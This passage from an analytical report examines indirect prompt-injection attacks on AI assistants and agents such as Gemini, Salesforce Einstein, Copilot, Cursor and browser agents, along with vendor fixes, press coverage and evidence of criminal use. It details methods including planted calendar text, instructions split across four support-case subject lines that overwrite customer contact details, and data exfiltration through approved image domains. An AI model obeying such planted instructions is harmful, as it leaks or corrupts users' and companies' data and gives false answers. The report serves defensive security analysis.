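- **Chaining prevention** would let only the orchestrator start agents, which was also already the rule, and would require the user's confirmation when one request sets off several tools. Delayed invocation spreads the tool calls over two requests, so on its own this would probably miss the attack on the windows.
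- **Input and output validation** would use fixed rules to look for suspicious text, including the @ sign that the researchers' instructions used to call another agent. This could have caught the title before it reached the orchestrator.
- **Control flow integrity** would stop the assistant from starting agents after it had used a tool that brings in outside data, or make it ask the user first.
- **A/B testing** would run the request once with the outside data and once without it, and ask the user to confirm if the outcomes differed.

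Control flow integrity looks like the best fit, provided that the restriction lasts beyond the current turn. Rehberger recommends the same thing in simpler terms, saying that every sensitive tool call should need the user's confirmation once untrusted data has entered a conversation. This would interrupt users often, because an assistant that reads email and calendars will have untrusted data in most of its conversations.

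A/B testing, which here means running the same request with and without the calendar data, should also catch the attack on the windows, because a word of thanks opens them only when that data is present. But the two runs would also differ for many legitimate requests that depend on outside data, such as asking Gemini to join the video call listed in the next meeting. The assistant would also have to do the work twice.

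The researchers suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, and an easy way to reverse an action afterwards. Reversal works for actions such as opening a window, but not for the theft of an email.

### Einstein and the four support cases

Salesforce's defence was stricter than Google's. Einstein's model chose the tool, but ordinary software displayed the result without the model processing it. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines*, the technical account of the Einstein attack in AgentFlayer, calls this a deliberate sacrifice of usability for security. If no model read the customer records, instructions hidden in them should have had no effect.

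But Einstein could answer follow-up questions about the records it had displayed, which meant that the records stayed in the conversation and the model read them on the next turn. Zenity Labs tested this by planting a false name for the user in the subject line of a support case. They asked Einstein for the open cases and then for the user's name, and Einstein gave the planted one. In a second test, a planted instruction made Einstein answer a question about the available accounts with two invented names instead of looking up the accounts.

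Zenity Labs calls such instructions "prompt mines" and credits Rehberger's technique as the inspiration. A mine could still work five turns after entering the conversation. It could also stay hidden, because Einstein displayed only the first three records while the model had access to the rest.

As with the Jira tickets, someone without an account at the target company could plant the text by emailing its support address or filling in an open web form.

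The length of the text was a harder problem. The subject line was the only free-text field that the query returned, and Salesforce limited it to 255 characters. That was enough for a false name but not for a series of tool calls. Zenity Labs therefore split the instructions across four cases, which gave them up to 1,020 characters:

- One case presented the text in the others as a new company policy.
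- One described the first case as a request to change every customer's contact details, and told Einstein to look up the customers' identifiers.
- One told Einstein to run the update tool repeatedly with those identifiers.
- One told Einstein to carry out the first case when the user asked about it, instead of describing it.

The query returned all four subject lines together, so the model could read them as one set of instructions. An employee then had to ask for the open cases and then ask what the first one was about. At the second question, Einstein replaced the customers' contact details with an address the attacker had chosen. The attack is zero-click only in Zenity's looser sense, since it depends on two particular questions in order. That is a natural way to work through a list of cases, but an employee might just as easily ask about the second case or open the record directly.

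The attack also required an administrator to have added an action that updates customer contacts, because the standard version of Einstein could read records but not change them. Salesforce supplied this action ready-made, and installing it took two clicks. Zenity Labs considers it likely that companies add such actions but gives no figure for how many have.

A company could have limited the damage by showing an employee the affected records and new values and requiring approval for each batch of changes. Salesforce could also have removed tool results from the conversation after displaying them, but employees could then not have asked useful follow-up questions about them. Without an added action that changes records, the same four cases could not have altered the database, but a planted instruction could still have made Einstein give false answers.

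## Vendor fixes, press coverage and later attacks

At least four of the vendors had known about the attacks for weeks or months before Black Hat. The table shows when the researchers privately reported each attack, if they published the date.

| Product | Date reported | Response | Type of fix | Disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | February 21, 2025 | Microsoft issued a fix on April 24 | Apparently a classifier | Whether it stops reworded attacks |
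| Gemini (calendar attacks) | February 22, 2025 | Google described new defences in June | Confirmations, link handling, classifiers | When each defence took effect |
| Gemini (Zenity's attacks) | Zenity gives no date | Google says new defences fix "this type of issue" | The same set of defences | Zenity said the vendor would not fix it |
| Cursor | June 27, 2025 | Cursor called it a known issue on June 30 | None, only advice to users | Who should prevent the attack |
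| Salesforce Einstein | Zenity gives no date | Salesforce says it fixed the flaw on July 11 | Not disclosed | Zenity wrote in August that the attack still worked |
| ChatGPT | Zenity gives no date | OpenAI blocked the technique, according to Zenity | Not disclosed | How much the first fix covered |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Zenity gives no date | "Won't fix", according to Zenity | None known | What exactly Zenity reported |

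### How the vendors responded

Microsoft's response is the best documented. According to Zenity Labs, Microsoft confirmed the Copilot Studio attack on March 13 and issued the fix about two months after the report. The next day, Zenity found that its attack emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty, but did not explain the fix. Zenity concluded from tests that Microsoft had mainly added a prompt-injection classifier, a model meant to detect and block injected instructions before the agent acts on them.

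Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days to prepare its defences and met them online on March 6. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on June 13, thanks the three researchers by name and lists five defences, in addition to training Gemini on examples of attacks:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter them out before Gemini answers.
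- Extra instructions around the content remind Gemini to do the user's task and ignore anything else.
- Gemini does not display images from external addresses, and it removes links that Google considers suspicious.
- The user has to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- A notice tells the user when one of the defences has blocked something.

Google was still rolling out the classifiers when it published the list. Tom's Hardware noted in *Google's AI could be tricked into enabling spam, revealing a user's location* that it was unclear when the defences had arrived. Nassi and colleagues write that the defences were either ineffective or not yet in place during their tests, so the 14 scenarios don't show how well the finished versions work, and Google's evidence comes from its own internal testing.

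Google called the researchers' techniques "theoretical" in a statement for their paper. The word is odd because the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's live products, although they attacked only their own accounts.

Cursor answered within three days but did not promise a change. According to Zenity Labs, Cursor told users to review each MCP server before installing it, to connect only servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files in a settings file that keeps the agent away from them. This advice doesn't fit the attack very well. Jira is a reputable service that most developers would approve, and the danger comes from text that strangers put in it. Cursor recommended the settings file for secrets in the project, but Simakov's second test targeted credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. Zenity also recommends the file, but only as a best-effort control.

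Zenity's post on the ChatGPT attack has no disclosure timeline, and SecurityWeek's report that OpenAI had fixed the flaw is based on what Zenity said. The index of public web addresses that OpenAI described in 2026 would stop this version of the attack, whatever the first fix did.

### The dispute over "won't fix"

Zenity told SecurityWeek that the vendors had patched ChatGPT and Copilot Studio and had marked the other flaws "won't fix". Google and Salesforce objected, and SecurityWeek added their replies to its article. It published no reply from Cursor, or from Microsoft about Microsoft 365 Copilot.

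Google said it had recently deployed layered defences that "fix this type of issue". This may not contradict Zenity, because Google could have declined to write a specific patch for Zenity's report and relied on its general defences instead. Some of those defences don't apply to Zenity's main Gemini example, in which the assistant gives the attacker's bank account instead of the one the user asked for. Gemini takes no action for the user to confirm and displays no link for Google to remove, so Google would have to catch the planted text with a classifier or rely on the model to ignore it.

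Salesforce and Zenity Labs give conflicting accounts of whether the attack was fixed. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed "the specific issue" on July 11, tested the fix and found that the attack no longer worked. Zenity Labs wrote in a post that Salesforce had said its engineers already knew of the problem and had offered no date for a fix, and that "as of today, the attack still works". The Zenity Labs archive dates the post to August 14, 34 days after the date Salesforce gave for the fix and about a week after the conference.

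The post does not date Zenity's last test, so Zenity may have written the sentence before July 11 and published it unchanged. Or Salesforce may have blocked one version of the attack while another still worked, which would fit the phrase "the specific issue". Neither party published a dated test or a description of the fix, either of which could have settled the question. Salesforce's date is therefore good evidence that it changed something in July, but not that it had dealt with planted instructions in general.

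### What the different fixes can stop

A classifier like the one Zenity inferred Microsoft was using is quick to deploy and leaves the agent's abilities intact, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the text. Zenity compares blocking one attack text to adding one more sample to a list of known malware. The company sells a competing form of protection, so it has a reason to play down classifiers, but it succeeded against ChatGPT and Cursor by rewording its requests, which supports its argument.

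Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one success. If someone emails a customer-service agent 100 differently worded attacks, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better. Still, "worthless" seems too strong, because the company might notice a hundred strange emails, and the filter would stop most careless attackers.

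A vendor can instead use a hard boundary to block one route by which data leaves, such as a rule that stops Gemini from displaying external images. That rule doesn't prevent data from leaving by email, or an attack from changing records without sending anything out.

The broadest approach, which Rehberger recommends, is to limit what an agent may do after it has read untrusted content. It doesn't require the vendor to recognise the malicious text or foresee every way data could get out. Of the announced fixes, Google's confirmations come closest to this. Google says they cover "certain actions", but does not say that the rules become stricter after the agent reads outside text. Cursor already had a less selective version, an approval step that many developers switch off.

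### How the press reported the attacks

Coverage differed most over whether the victim had to do anything. Ynet's *In first, Israeli cybersecurity firm exposes ChatGPT vulnerability* called the ChatGPT attack a global first that let hackers take control of accounts without any user interaction. But Rehberger had already used planted text to steal data from ChatGPT, and the new attack required the victim to give ChatGPT the document. TechSpot called it a "true 'zero-click' threat" because the attacker could share the file through Google Drive. The victim doesn't have to click anything for the file to be shared, but sharing it doesn't start the attack.

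The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* was more accurate, describing attacks that need "little or no user interaction". SecurityWeek limited the claim of no interaction to "some cases" and mentioned that the victim tells ChatGPT to process the file. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*, which summarises WIRED's coverage, mentioned that the victim of the Gemini attack asks for a calendar summary and then thanks the assistant.

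Several outlets also repeated Zenity's larger claims about Copilot Studio. SecurityWeek wrote that an attacker could obtain a company's entire CRM, and Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users, wrote that Microsoft's agent had leaked "entire CRM databases". In Zenity's test, a copy of the agent had leaked dozens of records. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* explained that Zenity had attacked a copy connected to a Salesforce test environment, and that the original emails no longer worked. But it also repeated Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public agents remained "wide open" to similar attacks. Zenity's scan had shown only that outsiders could talk to those agents.

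SecurityWeek gave the best account of which flaws the vendors had patched because it added their replies. The Decoder repeated Salesforce's July 11 date. Neither outlet could report the contradiction in Zenity's post, which was published later.

SecurityWeek and The Decoder identified Zenity as a security company without mentioning that it sells protection against these attacks. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) addressed this problem more directly. Its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but still found Zenity's July account of the Copilot Studio attack "sobering reading". That assessment seems about right, because the account describes the steps of the attack and Microsoft had confirmed the behaviour.

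### Later attacks on Salesforce and Microsoft products

On July 28, 2025, 17 days after the date Salesforce gives for its Einstein fix, researchers at Noma reported a related flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. They called it ForcedLeak. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The attacker hid instructions in the description field of a public web form for potential customers. Zenity had to split up its instructions to fit Einstein's 255-character subject lines, but Noma did not, because the description field held about 42,000 characters.

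The attack sent out the stolen data in the address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved web domains, but one domain on its list had expired. The researchers registered it and collected the data from their server's logs (Willison, 2025). Salesforce corrected the list and then introduced a rule, effective September 8, that stops its agents from producing links to untrusted domains. Noma published the attack on September 25.

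Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks* points out that ForcedLeak began in much the same way as Zenity's own attack on Einstein, with text planted through a public form. Whatever Salesforce changed on July 11 evidently did not stop planted text from controlling its other agents. The September rule is a hard boundary and clearly improves protection against theft through links, but it would not have prevented the Einstein attack, which overwrote customers' contact details without needing to send anything to an outside address.

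SearchLeak, a 2026 attack from the security firm Varonis, also used an approved address to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, the attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which link filters would not normally block. Copilot had the same access to company data as the person who clicked. The attack then exploited a race condition, a flaw that depends on the order in which a program's steps finish. Microsoft restricted where the page could load images from, but the approved sites included Bing's image search. Bing would fetch any address it received, so the attacker could pass the data through it.

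ChatGPT's link check had the same weakness in 2025. Both products enforced their rules correctly, but the rules approved whole sites when they should have accounted for what a request to each site could do. A vendor can fix each such rule once it finds it.

Varonis had reported another Copilot attack, Reprompt, in August 2025. The attacker put a prompt inside a link, and Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Windows Central (2026) writes that Copilot would normally refuse to send data to the attacker's server, but Varonis worded the prompt so that Copilot complied. Microsoft had patched the flaw by January 13, 2026.

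Neither SearchLeak nor Reprompt tests the April 2025 fix, which was for Copilot Studio. The closer comparison is Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), which describes a travel-booking agent that Tenable built on that platform. A customer could change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 just by asking. This was a direct prompt injection, because the attacker typed to the agent. It worked partly because of an ordinary permissions mistake. The agent needed permission to edit bookings, and that permission also covered the price. Even a perfect classifier for incoming emails would not fix this, but a tool that could not write to the price field would have prevented the change however the request was worded.

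### Gemini's calendar and the browser agents

In January 2026, findings from the security firm Miggo showed that Gemini could still be attacked through a calendar invitation. This is the most direct test of Google's 2025 defences. According to SecurityWeek, the planted instructions made Gemini create a calendar event containing details of the victim's private meetings, and the attacker could read that event. Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it.

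The instructions resembled ordinary user requests, which made them hard for a classifier to recognise. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) reports that the attack got past Google's check because the instructions appeared safe. The data also left through the calendar itself, so removing suspicious links and external images would not have helped. Asking the user to confirm before Gemini created the event might have helped, if the user read the event's contents. Google's example of an action needing confirmation was deleting an event, and creating one probably looked harmless by comparison.

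Android Authority reports that Google then added new protections against this type of attack. By April 2026, Google was describing the problem more cautiously than its spokesperson had in August 2025. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

Zenity returned to Black Hat in August 2026 with attacks on browser agents, which read web pages and click on them for the user. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge as targets. Zenity called the flaws PleaseFix, after ClickFix, an older trick that uses a web page to get a person to run a harmful command. The attacks could steal information, take over accounts and in some cases give the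 attacker control of the user's device.

A browser agent has nearly everything an attacker needs, because it reads pages that anyone can write, can use the websites where the user is logged in, and can send data out by visiting another page. The vendors could not simply copy their 2025 fixes, because a browser has to visit unfamiliar addresses. Zenity says the attacks succeeded at least once against every major agentic browser it tested, but this does not show how often they work. In the same summary of the conference, the company announced that it had raised $125 million.

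At least one vendor has since handled a report faster than Microsoft did in 2025, when its fix for Copilot Studio took 62 days. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity disclosed a ChatGPT flaw called AgentForger on June 4, 2026, and that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the flaw by June 8.

### Whether criminals use these attacks

Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that prompt injection was mostly a subject of academic research and rarely appeared in real attacks. Andy Wen of Google Workspace called real cases "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget. Google had an interest in reassuring its users, but the researchers at Black Hat had attacked their own accounts and test systems, so their work didn't contradict the claim that real attacks were rare.

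In March 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which argues that criminals had begun to use the technique. Its clearest example is a scam page advertising "military glasses", with hidden text telling any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve it. On other pages, Unit 42 found planted instructions to make payments, reveal sensitive information or destroy data. It counted 22 ways of hiding or wording these instructions.

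These are real attempts, but Unit 42 could seldom see whether one had worked. It therefore rated severity by what the attacker was trying to do, so a "critical" case may have harmed nobody. It knew of no confirmed case in which hidden text had fooled a working ad-checking system. Palo Alto Networks sells products that it recommends for defending against these attacks.

In April, Google published the results of its own search of the public web. Google used an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It looked for known patterns of injected text, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining cases were harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks.

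The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes one example, in which websites told an assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought this simple attack was unlikely to succeed, and found that attackers had mostly not copied the advanced methods in published research.

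It was probably still fair to call sophisticated attacks on the public web "rare" in early 2026, though attempts were increasing. It is harder to judge how common attacks like those shown at Black Hat in 2025 were. Google chose to study the public web partly because it is easy to observe, whereas those attacks arrived through private inboxes, calendars and support systems. A search for known patterns would also tend to miss instructions that look as ordinary as Miggo's.

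In August 2026, Zenity reported a more serious case, an active campaign to steal login credentials through AI agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent how to do a task. Zenity published the finding as it launched a free service for checking skills, but the campaign was a real criminal attack rather than a demonstration. Users install skills deliberately, so the attack is more like a malicious app than an email from a stranger.
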